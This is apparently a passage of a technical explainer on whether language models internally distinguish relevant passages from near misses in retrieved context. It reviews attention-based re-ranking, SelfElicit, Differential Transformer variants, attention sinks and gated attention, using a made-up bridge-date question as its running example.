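In *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, Yeh and Li (2026) studied larger models, including Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-Next-80B. They placed one document before each question and compared the final layer's vector at the last token with the vector for the question alone. In a two-dimensional plot, random documents moved the vector further than relevant documents or near misses did.

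Gemma3-27B's replies help to explain the plot. The table covers TriviaQA questions that the instruction-tuned version couldn't answer without a document.

| Document | Correct | Incorrect | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 65.2% | 27.8% | 7.0% |
| Near miss | 0.7% | 25.1% | 74.2% |
| Random | 0% | 1.9% | 98.1% |

The model nearly always declined to answer from a random document. In the base version, which declined far less often, random documents caused much less movement. A probe trained to tell relevant documents from random ones could therefore score well by detecting that the model is about to decline. It might be useless for detecting the near misses that the model does answer from, which are the ones that matter in the Harlow case.

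The vector must contain some information about near misses too, because the model declined about ten times as often with them as with relevant documents. The plot shows only the two directions with the most variation, so a smaller difference could easily be absent from it. But the model evidently used this information in its replies. The hypothesis concerns the other quarter of the near-miss prompts, where the model gave a wrong answer. The averages don't show whether the information was still present there.

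*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) describes a probe that instead detects whether a statement conflicts with what the model learned in training. Conflicting and agreeing statements formed separate clusters, which became less distinct when the context also contained irrelevant text. Such a probe couldn't help with the Harlow Bridge example, because the bridge is made up and neither passage conflicts with anything the model has learned.

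### Using attention to rank passages

Attention offers a way to look for the signal without training a probe. Chen, Jiménez Gutiérrez and Su (2024), in *Attention in Large Language Models Yields Efficient Zero-Shot Re-Rankers*, put a set of documents before a search query and ranked them by the attention they received from the query's words. Their method, in-context re-ranking, gives each document token j the score

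sⱼ(Q) = (1/|Q|) Σ_ℓ Σ_h Σᵢ aᵢⱼ

where i runs over the tokens of the query Q, and the other sums run over all layers ℓ and heads h. They then ran the prompt again with "N/A" in place of the query and subtracted the second score from the first:

score(D) = Σⱼ [sⱼ(Q) − sⱼ("N/A")]

where j runs over the tokens of document D. The subtraction, called calibration, removes attention that a document would get whatever the query was. For example, suppose passage A gets a score of 0.20 with the Harlow question and 0.12 with "N/A", while passage B gets 0.24 and 0.21. Passage B has the higher raw score, but after calibration passage A leads by 0.08 to 0.03. In the real models, the "N/A" scores were high at the beginning and end of the list, and for titles, names and punctuation.

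Chen and colleagues compared this attention ranking with one that the same model wrote out. They scored both by nDCG@10, which rewards a ranking for placing relevant documents near the top (100 is perfect). With Llama-3.1-8B, the attention ranking scored 60.4 and the written one 52.0 when averaged over all queries, but the scores were 49.1 and 48.6 when each dataset counted equally. So most of the advantage came from a few datasets, especially the fact-checking dataset FEVER, where the attention ranking scored 84.5 and the written one 66.7.

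One false claim in FEVER said that Krzysztof Kieślowski directed *Night of the Living Dead*. The model's written ranking put a near miss, a passage about another film by Kieślowski, first and the passage naming the real director 28th. The attention ranking put the right passage first and the near miss fourth. On DBPedia-Entity, where many irrelevant documents share words with the query, the attention ranking scored lower than the written ranking, 35.3 against 41.4. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards matching words, the weakness that the second condition is meant to expose.

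The relevance signal may also be in the wrong place to affect the answer directly. When Chen and colleagues used attention from only the last token, average scores on two of the datasets fell from 57.1 to 46.3. Much of the information about relevance seems to be in how the question's earlier words attend. Because the answer has to form at the last token, another head would have to carry that information forward before it could affect the answer.

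### When calibration removes the signal

Calibration works only if the "N/A" run contains no information about relevance. Karypis, Rajaby Faghihi and colleagues (2026) tested this on three small open models in *How Calibration Content Shapes Attention-Based Reranking*. Calibration worked as intended for plain queries. With calibration, shuffling the documents changed Llama-3.1-8B's scores less, and its nDCG on scientific claims rose from 0.548 to 0.655, where 1 is perfect.

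On InstructIR, however, where a long description of the user accompanies each query, calibration lowered Llama's score from 0.677 to 0.228. The calibration run replaced the query with "N/A" but kept the description, which was enough to draw attention to the relevant documents. Subtracting that run's attention therefore cancelled the signal. When Karypis and colleagues also removed the description from the calibration run, the score rose to 0.810.

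They also used two datasets whose queries contain negations or exclude certain results, which tests more than word matching. On these, attention had little or no advantage over rankings that the models wrote.

| Model | Negation: attention / written | Exclusion: attention / written |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.600 / 0.582 | 0.816 / 0.833 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.614 / 0.686 | 0.809 / 0.813 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.655 / 0.691 | 0.845 / 0.815 |

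If attention regularly contained a better judgement of relevance than the model could express, it should have shown up on queries like these.

### Choosing the heads that rank best

In-context re-ranking averages over every head, including many that don't track relevance. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* proposes keeping only the heads that track it best. Zhang and colleagues scored each head by how much attention the question's tokens gave to documents labelled relevant, using as few as 70 examples, and kept the 16 highest-scoring heads in small models.

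On LongMemEval, which asks questions about a long chat history, the selected heads in Llama-3.1-8B found 85.6% of the relevant passages, compared with 81.5% for ordinary retrieval heads, 73.2% for all heads together and 59.8% for 16 random ones. BM25, a standard search formula based on shared words, found 57.5%, so the selected heads must respond to more than word overlap. But random heads did as well as BM25, which suggests that a good part of the signal is a general resemblance between question and passage, which a near miss would also have.

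The selected heads also affect the answer. Masking 32 of them caused almost complete failure on the needle test, while masking 32 ordinary retrieval heads had a much smaller effect. Only 8 heads were in both groups. This partly meets the third condition, but masking removes everything a head contributes, not just its preference for relevant passages, and the needle test has no near misses.

### Is the signal still there when the answer is wrong?

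*SelfElicit* (Liu, Amjad and colleagues, 2025) measured how much attention each sentence in the context received as the model began its answer, separately for correct and incorrect answers. In the deeper layers of several open models, sentences containing the evidence got much more attention per token than the rest of the context, even when the answer was wrong.

The AUROC for individual sentences measures how well attention identified the evidence. It is the chance that a sentence with evidence scores higher than one without. In Llama-3.1-8B it was 0.91 on HotpotQA. The signal was weaker in the early layers, with an AUROC of 0.59 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.75 in the second, compared with over 0.9 in the last two quarters.

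These numbers could occur even if a near miss scored higher than the right sentence every time, so they support the hypothesis less strongly than they appear to. Suppose the context has one sentence with the answer and 20 without it, and one of those 20, a near miss, scores higher than the right sentence. The right sentence still scores higher than the other 19, so the AUROC is 0.95. Comparing averages has the same weakness. If the right sentence gets 0.10 of the attention, a near miss gets 0.20 and eight other sentences get 0.02 each, the right sentence gets 2.5 times the average of the rest but only half as much as the near miss.

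This may explain why Zhu and colleagues seemed to find the opposite. When their model answered incorrectly, its top contextual head gave more attention on average to the strongest irrelevant passage than to the relevant one. This is the comparison that matters for the Harlow question, although other heads may still have preferred the relevant passage.

In models that read images, the signal for relevant evidence is weaker when the answer is wrong, but still present. *Magnifying What Matters* (2026) reports that models reading text from an image attended to the evidence much more than to other text even when they answered incorrectly, though slightly less than when they answered correctly. In *Look at Where You Think* (2026), the five heads that best located the evidence gave it a larger share of their attention when the answer was correct than when it was wrong, in all 12 combinations of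 model and dataset. The differences ranged from 0.040 to 0.113, and the confidence interval excluded zero in nine of the 12.

A model can also pay more attention to relevant words in nearly every prompt and still answer poorly. *Concept-Grounded Attention* (2026) examined flan-t5-small, a very small Google model. On all 197 questions analysed, words linked to the right concepts got more attention than words linked to distractors, on average 2.8 times as much. Part of this difference was due to position, and correcting for distance reduced the ratio to 2.0. The model's answers had an F1 score of only 0.19.

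### Giving the signal back to the model

If a model has information about relevance that it fails to use, giving it that information should improve its answers. SelfElicit does this through the prompt. It runs the model until the first token of its answer and averages the attention to each sentence over the deeper half of the layers. It then puts text markers around every sentence whose average is at least half the highest, and asks the question again with an instruction to read the marked sentences carefully.

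For example, when asked which city Walter Giffen's home suburb belonged to, the model gave the suburb, "Norwood". SelfElicit marked the sentence saying that Norwood is a suburb of Adelaide, and the model then answered "Adelaide".

Liu and colleagues compared several ways of choosing what to mark. The table gives the exact-match scores on HotpotQA.

| Marked text | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
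| Nothing | 58.9 | 71.8 |
| The whole context | 60.7 | 71.3 |
| Sentences that the model listed as evidence when asked | 66.3 | 73.4 |
| Sentences chosen by attention | 68.5 | 75.9 |

Marking every sentence hardly helped, so the choice of sentences mattered. The 8B model gained most of the improvement when it listed the evidence itself. It could therefore identify much of the evidence when asked, but didn't make full use of it when answering directly.

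The benefit also depends less on accurate selection than the AUROC suggests. In a separate test with Llama-3.1-8B, the score was 61.9 when sentences were selected using the first quarter of the layers, even though those layers were only slightly better than chance at finding evidence, and 64.9 when the deeper half was used. When Liu and colleagues made the context about 15 times as long by adding distracting passages from Wikipedia, SelfElicit still beat the ordinary prompt, but both did worse than with the relevant passages alone.

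Zhang and colleagues went further and deleted everything except the passages that the model's own attention heads ranked highest. For LongMemEval, they kept ten passages and had the same model answer from those. The results for Llama-3.2-3B help show how much the model's own ranking contributes.

| Passages chosen by | Relevant passages found | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| No selection (whole history) | – | 28.1% |
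| BM25 | 67.5% | 44.9% |
| Stella, a separate search model | 77.6% | 47.7% |
| The model's own heads | 86.1% | 48.6% |

A rise of 20.5 percentage points means that at least a fifth of the questions went from wrong to right. For many of these, the heads must have ranked the relevant passage highly in a prompt that the model had failed on. But BM25 achieved most of this gain by matching words. Most of the benefit seems to come from removing a long history, which any reasonable search method can do.

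A model can also find the right passage and still answer wrongly. On CLIPPER, which asks a model to check claims about a book, the same 3B model's heads found 94.6% of the relevant chapters, but its accuracy with the retrieved chapters was 24.4%, slightly below the 25.2% it got with the whole book. Llama-3.1-70B found 98.2% and improved from 63.9% to 74.1%. The small model could locate the evidence nearly as well as the large one but couldn't reason from it. This is also a gap between the information that can be read from a model's heads and the information it uses, but distraction doesn't cause it.

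Later methods change attention directly. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* uses a probe to flag statements, then fine-tunes the model to attend to them by adding a penalty, the average of 1 − aᵢⱼ over the flagged tokens, where aᵢⱼ is an attention weight. On questions whose context contradicted Llama-3.1-8B's training, exact-match accuracy rose from 49.0% to 91.7%. The rise can't be attributed to the probe's signal alone, because the method also filters the context with a separate search model and trains on examples where the context is right.

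*Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) lets a model restrict its attention to selected chunks of a long text by writing a marker, and return to the full text later. In one example, Gemma-4-31B found a surname in one chunk, then went back to the full text and found the full name in another. In a second, it went back to a chunk to recheck a value and found the right one in the chunk before. These are individual examples, but they show one way for a model to correct a wrong choice of passage, which a single pass of attention doesn't allow.

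### Testing whether the signal is used

None of these methods changes only the signal. SelfElicit adds words to the prompt, and deleting passages shortens it. *The Evidence Anchoring Boundary* (2026), a study of models that take images and text, found that attention maps gave no stable rule for when a correction would improve a model's answer.

A direct test could start with Harlow prompts that the model answers with 1954. The researcher would first check whether a probe or a set of heads ranks passage A above passage B in each prompt. Where it does, the researcher would strengthen that signal, for example by adding the probe's direction for "passage A" to the residual stream, with a random direction of the same length as a control. If only the probe's direction changes the answer to 1931, the model can use the signal, but it was too weak to decide the answer.

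If nothing changes, the researcher could take prompts that the model answers correctly and push the signal towards passage B instead. An answer of 1954 would mean that the signal normally affects the answer but that something else overrode it in the failed prompts. If the answer stayed at 1931, the signal found by the probe would probably be a by-product that doesn't affect the answer. In the prompts where the signal already favours passage B, the model identified the wrong passage as relevant, so these are not cases of "know but not tell".

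## Does subtracting one attention map from another cancel the noise?

The interventions described so far alter a model that has already been trained. Another option is to train a new model with a different attention formula. In *Differential Transformer* (2024), Ye and colleagues gave each head two attention maps, each a full set of softmax weights, and subtracted one from the other. They expected the weight on irrelevant text to appear in both maps and cancel, leaving the weight on relevant text.

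### Two maps and a subtraction

A differential head reading from the last position does the following:

1. It computes two queries at that position and two keys for every token it can read, but only one value per token.
2. It applies softmax to each set of query–key scores separately. This gives a main map with weights aⱼ and a subtracted map with weights bⱼ, and each map sums to one.
3. It combines the maps into a single weight for each token, wⱼ = aⱼ − λbⱼ.
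4. It adds up the values using these weights, Σⱼ wⱼvⱼ.
5. It rescales the resulting vector to a standard size and multiplies it by a constant. The output matrix then converts it to a head write as usual.

The factor λ sets how much of the subtracted map to remove. Every head in a layer uses the same λ, which the model learns in the form

λ = exp(u₁ · w₁) − exp(u₂ · w₂) + λ_init

Here u₁, w₁, u₂ and w₂ are learned vectors, and λ_init is a constant set for each layer, rising from 0.2 in the first towards 0.8 in the deepest. After training, λ is the same for every prompt. The constant in step 5 is 1 − λ_init. Differential heads are twice as wide as ordinary ones, so a model has half as many to keep its parameter count about the same.

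The combined weights sum to 1 − λ, and some of them can be negative. *DINT Transformer* (2025) treats the changed sum as a source of numerical instability and adds a term that brings the sum back to one.

Ye and colleagues compare the design to a differential amplifier, an electronic circuit that outputs the difference between two input signals and so removes interference that reaches both equally. But an engineer can run two wires side by side so that they pick up the same interference, while nothing in the attention formula makes the two maps contain the same noise. The model has to learn to match the noise through ordinary training on next-token prediction.

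### What happens to a near miss

Suppose the main map in the Harlow question gives 0.30 to "1931", 0.25 to "1954" and 0.45 to the background, and λ is 0.5. The result depends on where the subtracted map puts its weight.

| Subtracted map: "1931" / "1954" / background | Combined weight on "1931" | Combined weight on "1954" | Combined weight on background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 / 0.05 / 0.90 | 0.275 | 0.225 | 0 |
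| 0.05 / 0.40 / 0.55 | 0.275 | 0.05 | 0.175 |
| 0.40 / 0.40 / 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

When the subtracted map puts almost all its weight on the background, subtraction removes the background but leaves the near miss. The right year still leads by 0.05, as in the main map. The rescaling in step 5 can enlarge that lead, which would help a head whose output the background had diluted. But if the main map had given "1954" more weight than the right year, the rescaling would have enlarged the wrong year's lead.

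Background tokens can still affect a head's output when their combined weights sum to zero, because the individual weights may not be zero. Suppose the background consists of two words, with weights of 0.30 and 0.15 in the main map and 0.40 and 0.50 in the subtracted map. If the second map is multiplied by 0.5 before subtraction, the resulting weights are +0.10 and −0.10. They sum to zero, but the head still outputs 0.10 times the difference between the two words' values. Full cancellation requires the main map to match the scaled second map token by token.

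When the subtracted map gives 0.40 to "1954", the near miss almost disappears, but 0.175 of the background remains. The subtracted map's weights must also sum to one, so weight placed on the near miss can't cancel the background. With λ = 0.5, the subtraction removes only 0.5 in total, and the main map had 0.70 on unhelpful tokens.

To cancel the near miss, the subtracted map has to favour "1954" when the question is about the bridge and "1931" when it's about the tunnel. The model must therefore learn queries and keys that encode the type of structure. An ordinary head would need the same information to give the near miss a low score. But subtraction can bring a weight close to zero without a large gap between the scores. In Ye and colleagues' models, the largest query–key score was 38.8 with differential attention and 318 without it.

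An easier way to weaken a near miss is to subtract a map that attends equally to both years, as in the last row of the table. That map only has to find years near the word "Harlow". The right year then gets twice the weight of the wrong one, up from 1.2 times in the main map. However, the difference between their weights is still 0.05, most of the remaining weight is on the background, and the method works only if the main map ranks the right year first.

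### The original tests

Ye and colleagues trained models of about 3 billion parameters on the same data, with and without differential attention, and compared them. Their retrieval test hid several needles in 4,000 tokens of text. Each needle gave a "magic number" for a different city, and the model had to return the numbers for one or two of the cities.

| Needles in the text | Accuracy, standard model | Accuracy, differential model |
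|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| 6 | 0.55 | 0.85 |

The test asked for two numbers whether there were two needles or six, so the two-needle version had no distracting needles and the six-needle version had four near misses. Adding these four lowered the standard model's accuracy by 0.30 and the differential model's by only 0.07. This is the best evidence that differential attention helps against near misses as well as background text. The test is probably easier than the Harlow question, though, because each needle names a different city, while the names of the bridge and the tunnel are half the same.

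The advantage was larger in long texts. After further training on longer sequences, the differential model's accuracy with eight needles was stable from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, while the standard model's declined. Ye and colleagues report the largest improvement, 76%, at 64,000 tokens with the answer a quarter of the way into the text.

"Differential Transformer" also measured attention in the retrieval task. When the answer was at the end of the context, the differential model gave it 0.40 of its normalised attention, compared with 0.09 in the standard model. Attention noise was 0.01 instead of 0.49. These figures fit the idea of noise cancellation, but the noise figure combines the other needles with the filler, so it doesn't show how much attention the other needles kept. If the measure adds positive and negative weights together, the noise figure may also be low partly because weights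 on different tokens cancel out, as in the example with two background words.

On HotpotQA, which asks questions about several documents, GPT-4o judged 46% of the differential model's answers accurate, compared with 36% of the standard model's. With only 100 examples, a gap of that size could be due to chance, but the differential model was also more accurate on all five of the other question-answering and summarisation datasets. HotpotQA includes irrelevant passages, but Ye and colleagues didn't vary how many there were or how similar they were to the question, so it's unclear whether the differential model did better because it was less distracted by them.

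In an ablation with 1.4-billion-parameter models, differential attention lowered the language-modelling loss, the average error in predicting the next token, from 3.087 to 3.062. Without the per-head rescaling, the loss rose to 3.122, worse than the standard model's, and Ye and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. Adding the same rescaling to a standard model barely changed the loss (3.086), so rescaling alone can't explain the improvement.

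The same experiment suggests that better retrieval is only part of the explanation. The loss fell by 0.018 for tokens that completed a phrase already seen in the context, and by 0.025 for the remaining tokens, which the model mostly couldn't copy from the context. The retrieval gain is proportionally larger, but differential attention evidently also improves predictions that don't depend on finding the right earlier passage.

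### Version 2

*Differential Transformer V2* (Ye, Dong and colleagues at Microsoft Research, 2026) presents a revised design that generates text faster and is more stable in large training runs.

Version 2 pairs heads that have separate queries but the same keys and values. To generate each token, a model has to load the stored keys and values of earlier tokens. The original design loads the values twice, which slows generation. Version 2 adds only queries, which the model doesn't need to store, so it generates text about as fast as a standard transformer.

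The two maps must also share the same values for the subtraction to work. If they used different values, equal weights on the pottery sentence would produce different vectors, which wouldn't cancel when subtracted. When Ye and colleagues paired heads with different keys and values, training became unstable and the loss rose.

Sharing the keys may make near misses harder to suppress, although nobody appears to have tested this. In the original design, the subtracted map has its own keys, which could encode the difference between a bridge and a tunnel even if the main map's keys don't. In version 2, if "1931" and "1954" have the same key, both maps give them equal weights, so their weights remain equal after subtraction, whatever the value of λ.

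Version 2 also removes the rescaling of each head's output. The reason is that averaging many unrelated values produces a small vector. If a head spreads its attention evenly over n tokens whose values are uncorrelated and have a typical size of 1, the average has a size of about

1 / √n

For 8,192 tokens this is about 0.011, so rescaling it to 1 multiplies it by roughly 90. Ye and colleagues found that this caused very large gradients and unstable training. The rescaling also meant that a head still wrote a full-sized vector when it had no relevant tokens to attend to. Without the rescaling, the head's output can be close to zero, so it adds almost nothing, which output gates also make possible.

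The factor λ is no longer one number for the whole layer. For the token at position i, each pair of heads computes

λᵢ = sigmoid(xᵢ · w)

where xᵢ is the token's vector, w is a learned vector, and the sigmoid function keeps the result between 0 and 1. The amount of subtraction can now vary with the question. But λᵢ multiplies the whole subtracted map, so raising it can't widen the right year's lead unless that map gives "1954" more weight than "1931".

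Ye and colleagues also tested simpler versions. Subtracting the maps without λ made the heads' outputs too small at the start of training, and removing the sigmoid left the outputs without an upper limit. Both changes raised the loss. Replacing version 2 with an ordinary transformer that had more heads and the same number of parameters also raised the loss, so version 2's advantage doesn't come just from extra parameters.

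At one trillion training tokens, version 2 had a loss 0.02 to 0.03 lower than the standard transformer, which makes the correct next token about 2% to 3% more likely on average. The experiments included production-scale models but no long-context tests yet. Ye and colleagues promised a more formal report after the experiments finished, but none appears to have been published yet. The retrieval results for the original version may therefore not hold for version 2, which changes both the keys and the rescaling.

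### Is noise cancellation the right explanation?

Kong, Jang and Kwak (2025), in *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions*, trained their own differential model because the original weights weren't public. Its two attention maps were more alike on ordinary tokens than on the 5% of tokens that received the most attention. This is what we would expect if subtraction cancels noise, since it should remove what the maps share and preserve their differences on important tokens.

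But except in the lowest layers, fewer of the resulting attention weights were close to zero than in a standard transformer, and the attention was more spread out. Many tokens had clearly negative weights. Kong and colleagues therefore argue that the subtraction both suppresses irrelevant text and lets the model use that text as evidence against an answer.

The Harlow question shows why a negative weight can be useful. In an ordinary head, the attention weight can only make the vector written for "1954" larger or smaller, but a negative weight reverses its direction. If the subtracted map gave 0.60 to "1954", the combined weight in the earlier example would be 0.25 − 0.30 = −0.05. A head that normally copies the years it reads would then lower the logit of "1954", although the same head could raise it in a question about the tunnel.

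Kong and colleagues found examples of this in sentences with two names, where the model had to complete the sentence with one of them. Differential attention gave the irrelevant name a negative weight, while standard attention gave it a high positive one. These were individual examples, and the researchers didn't test whether removing the negative weights changed the answers.

They also found that the differential model's heads duplicated one another less and contributed more evenly. Using fewer, wider heads alone didn't have this effect. Training was also smoother, but most of this advantage disappeared when λ was fixed instead of learned. Any of these changes could lower the loss even if the model didn't become better at ignoring distractors.

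To bring these benefits to existing models, Kong and colleagues developed DEX, which subtracts a transformed copy of a head's output from the output itself:

O′ = O − λf(O)

DEX has only one attention map, and the function f is a learned projection. If f is linear, as projections usually are, this step changes only what the head outputs from the tokens it attends to, and can't cancel the attention weight on any of them. DEX still raised the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B from 66.9% to 78.3% when the model had to find one of eight needles, which suggests that a model can get better at ignoring distracting needles without subtracting a second map. However, adding DEX also involved retraining the key, value and output matrices on 887 million tokens, and the published retrieval comparison is with the original Llama model, so the extra training may account for some of the gain.

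According to the article on version 2, two ordinary heads with the same keys and values could perform the subtraction if their output matrices were exact opposites. Ye and colleagues assume that training rarely finds this solution, because two large sets of numbers would have to match almost perfectly. If they're right, differential attention makes an existing ability much easier to learn rather than adding a new one. This is compatible with Kong and colleagues' findings about negative weights, because a pair of ordinary heads can produce such weights even though a single head can't.

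Ghoshal, Buckchash and colleagues (2026), in *NDT*, reject noise cancellation more directly. Their Non-Differential Transformer adds the maps together:

a + λ₁b + λ₂c + …

They argue that several maps help because each can specialise in a different aspect of the text. The additive model correctly classified 85.56% of a set of film reviews as positive or negative, compared with 84.20% for a differential model and 83.99% for a standard one.

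This is weak evidence against subtraction. Ghoshal and colleagues tried 12 versions of their model on each of four datasets and compared the best with a single differential model, which favours theirs. On Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops, every version restricted to positive weights scored slightly below the differential model. The best version on Yelp could use weights of either sign and learned negative ones, so it was subtracting. More importantly, deciding whether a review is favourable doesn't require a model to choose between the right passage and a similar but wrong one. The results suggest that several maps can help without subtraction, but they don't suggest that subtraction is useless in retrieval.

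*Integral Transformer* (2025) instead treats noise as random variation in the query–key scores, and averages several sets of scores before applying softmax. If a background word scores +2 in one set and −2 in another, its average is zero. But if "1954" scores 4 in both because it resembles the right answer, its average is still 4. Like subtracting the background, averaging removes random noise more easily than it removes a high score caused by a real resemblance to the answer.

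### Sharing the subtracted maps

The original design gives every main map its own subtracted map, so half of the softmax computations go towards estimating noise. In *Grouped Differential Attention* (2025), the AI company Motif Technologies questioned this even split and had several main maps share one subtracted map, which leaves more of the computation for finding relevant text.

The company trained models of about 0.9 billion parameters with 48 maps each and compared their average scores on seven standard benchmarks.

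| Main maps : subtracted maps | Change in average score relative to 1:1 |
|---|---|
| 2:1 | −0.28% |
| 3:1 | +0.88% |
| 5:1 | −0.08% |
| 11:1 | −2.01% |

The best ratio raised the average score only from 36.8 to 37.1, and the ratios on either side of it did slightly worse than the original design. Differences this small may come from random variation between training runs, so the table supports only the conclusion that a model can do without many of its subtracted maps, though having very few seems to hurt. None of these benchmarks tests a model with distracting passages.

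Sharing a subtracted map among several heads could make near misses harder to suppress, because the map can remove only what is unhelpful to all of them. General background is easy to remove this way, but one head may need the tunnel's date while another needs the bridge's. The benchmark scores don't show whether sharing has this effect in practice.

The company used a ratio of 4:1 in a much larger model, described in *Motif 3* (2026). Each attention layer has 64 main maps and 16 subtracted ones. The model has 314 billion parameters, uses about 13 billion of them for each token, and accepts contexts of up to 256,000 tokens. As in version 2 of the Differential Transformer, both kinds of map use the same keys and values, and λ depends on the token and the head. The model also compresses its stored keys and values to save memory, and applies an output gate after the subtraction.

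In a comparison at about 10 billion parameters, this design reached a loss of 3.2 with 9.2% fewer training tokens than attention with the same kind of compression but no subtraction. Some of that reduction may come from the output gate, unless the comparison model had one too. Motif 3 shows that developers can train differential attention at a scale far beyond the original 3-billion-parameter experiments. It doesn't isolate subtraction's effect on distraction, because it also differs from a standard transformer in many other ways.

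### Tests by other groups

Independent evidence comes mainly from models that process images. *Differential Multimodal Transformers* (2025) adds differential attention to PaliGemma, a Google model that reads images and text, and fine-tunes it. The model then had to find a target picture in a grid. The original model and a version fine-tuned without differential attention did well when the target was at the bottom left but poorly when it was on the right. With differential attention, accuracy fell at the bottom left but was more even across positions. This suggests that differential attention reduced the model's preference for one part of the image, which is different from helping it distinguish similar pictures.

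*Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) suggests that subtraction can make a model more sensitive to small changes in its input. Suppose a change raises a token's weight by 0.02 in the main map and lowers it by 0.02 in the subtracted map. With λ = 0.5, the combined weight rises by 0.03, compared with 0.02 for the main map alone. In the vision models tested, the two maps often responded in opposite directions, and small changes chosen to fool the models succeeded more often on differential models than on standard ones. The experiments didn't include natural changes to the input, so they don't show whether rewording a passage would have a similar effect on a language model.

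No independent test appears to have given a differential language model the right passage together with others that closely resemble it. Such a test would matter because similar passages may do much more harm than unrelated text, in which case a method that removes only the unrelated text would leave the more harmful passages in place. *The Distracting Effect* (2025) cites earlier work in which random passages didn't reduce answer quality but distracting ones did. It also confirms a finding that irrelevant passages are more distracting when a better search system selects them.

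*MUDDLE* (2026), a benchmark built from documents that combine text and images, separates same-topic distractors from random ones. A text version could compare standard and differential models trained on the same data, varying the share of same-topic distractors while keeping prompt length constant. If subtraction mainly removes diffuse noise, the differential model's advantage should shrink as same-topic distractors replace random ones. If subtraction also helps the model reject similar answers, the advantage should persist or grow, as it did when Ye and colleagues added more needles.

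## What do gates and attention sinks let a head ignore?

Because attention weights must sum to one, a head that copies years still adds something to the residual stream when the prompt is entirely about pottery. Attention sinks and gates both let the head write almost nothing in such a case, which is called abstention. The head needs a different ability for the Harlow question, where it must read useful information from passage A instead of passage B.

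### Where unused attention goes

Suppose a head can read 100 tokens and none of them matches its query. If the first token scores 7 and the other 99 score 0, the first token gets 92% of the attention. If its value vector is also close to zero, the head writes only about a twelfth of what it would write without this attention sink. The head can still respond to a token that does match, such as a year, which would get 95% of the attention if it scored 10.

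Ordinary training produces sinks of this kind. Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, trained a 350-million-parameter model in which the first token received 11% of the attention and had a value vector 36% as long as those of later tokens.

A sink logit does the same job without using a real token. It adds one term to the softmax denominator:

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(b) + Σₘ exp(sₘ))

Here b is a number that each head learns. The sink's share of the attention, exp(b) divided by the same denominator, goes to no token and adds nothing to the output. In 2023 Evan Miller proposed the simplest version, which sets b to 0 and so adds one to the denominator. OpenAI's gpt-oss models learn a separate b for every head, and MiMo-V2-Flash does too, according to Su and colleagues.

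*Heads of Security* (2026) points out that with a sink logit, lowering every token's score by the same amount moves attention from the text to the sink. With ordinary softmax, the attention weights would stay the same. If the sink logit b is 0 and all 100 tokens score −10, the tokens together get less than 0.5% of the attention.

The table adds a sink logit to the earlier Harlow example, in which "1931" scores 5, "1954" scores 4 and each background token scores 0.

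| Background tokens | Sink logit | Weight on "1931" | Weight on "1954" | Weight on background | Weight on sink |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | none | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.33 | – |
| 100 | b = 5 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | b = 5 | 0.014 | 0.005 | 0.97 | 0.014 |

The sink reduces every other token's weight by the same proportion, so the right year still has 2.7 times the weight of the wrong one. In the longer prompt, the background outweighs both the sink and the answer, so the head can no longer put most of its weight on the sink unless it also lowers the background's scores.

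*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* tests a sink that adjusts to context length. A model with 0.6 billion parameters had to find one relevant document among as many as 10,000. As the collection grew, that document's share of one layer's attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01, while the size of the output barely changed. The sink hardly helped, which makes sense because it can shrink the output but can't raise the relevant document's share. Multiplying the scores by log N and restricting attention to fewer documents raised the rate of correct first choices from 0.2% to 20.0% on one dataset.

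### Do sink logits replace the first token?

Wang measured attention in gpt-oss-20b. In the 12 layers that attend only to nearby text, the sink logits took 48% of the attention, and the first token got 0.3% of the rest. In the 12 layers that can attend to the whole prompt, the sink logits took 34%, but six of these layers gave 9% to 17% of the remaining attention to the first token. In those six layers, the first token's value vector was 1.1 to 2.9 times the typical length, so attending to it still added to the layer's output.

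*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) also reports first-token sinks in gpt-oss-20b, especially in the middle layers. It suggests that heads may still use the first token to add a fixed vector to the residual stream, which they can't do with the sink logit because it has no value vector. This would fit Wang's measurement of long value vectors, though neither study tested the explanation by changing those vectors.

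According to *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026), a gate on a head's output lets the head do nothing, but it doesn't provide another route for information that many positions share. A low score on the first token therefore isn't enough to show that a design has replaced everything sinks do.

### A gate on the head's output

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied each head's output by a learned gate:

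Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW)

Y is the weighted average of the values, before multiplication by the output matrix. X is the residual stream at the reading position, rescaled to a standard size, and W is a learned matrix. The sigmoid function σ turns each component of XW into a number between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies matching components. A version that needs less computation uses one gate value for the whole head.

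Qiu and colleagues compared more than 30 variants. They used models with 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of them active for each token, and smaller models with 1.7 billion parameters. The table shows some of the larger models after training on 400 billion tokens. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Change to the model | Added parameters (millions) | Perplexity |
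|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.026 |
| 48 query heads instead of 32 | 201 | 5.953 |
| Gate on head outputs, one number per component | 201 | 5.761 |
| Gate on head outputs, one number per head | 1.6 | 5.792 |
| Gate on values, one number per component | 25 | 5.820 |
| Gate on queries | 201 | 5.981 |
| Gate on keys | 25 | 6.016 |
| Gate after the output matrix | 100 | 6.017 |

The fall from 6.026 to 5.761 means the correct next token is about 4.6% more likely on average. Extra parameters can't explain this gain, since one number per head gave most of it while adding very few.

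The output gate also cut the share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. When Qiu and colleagues kept the gate from falling below 0.5, the share stayed at 45.1%. When they used the same gate values for every input, the share was 36.4%. The sink seems to fade only if the gate can close and its values depend on the current input.

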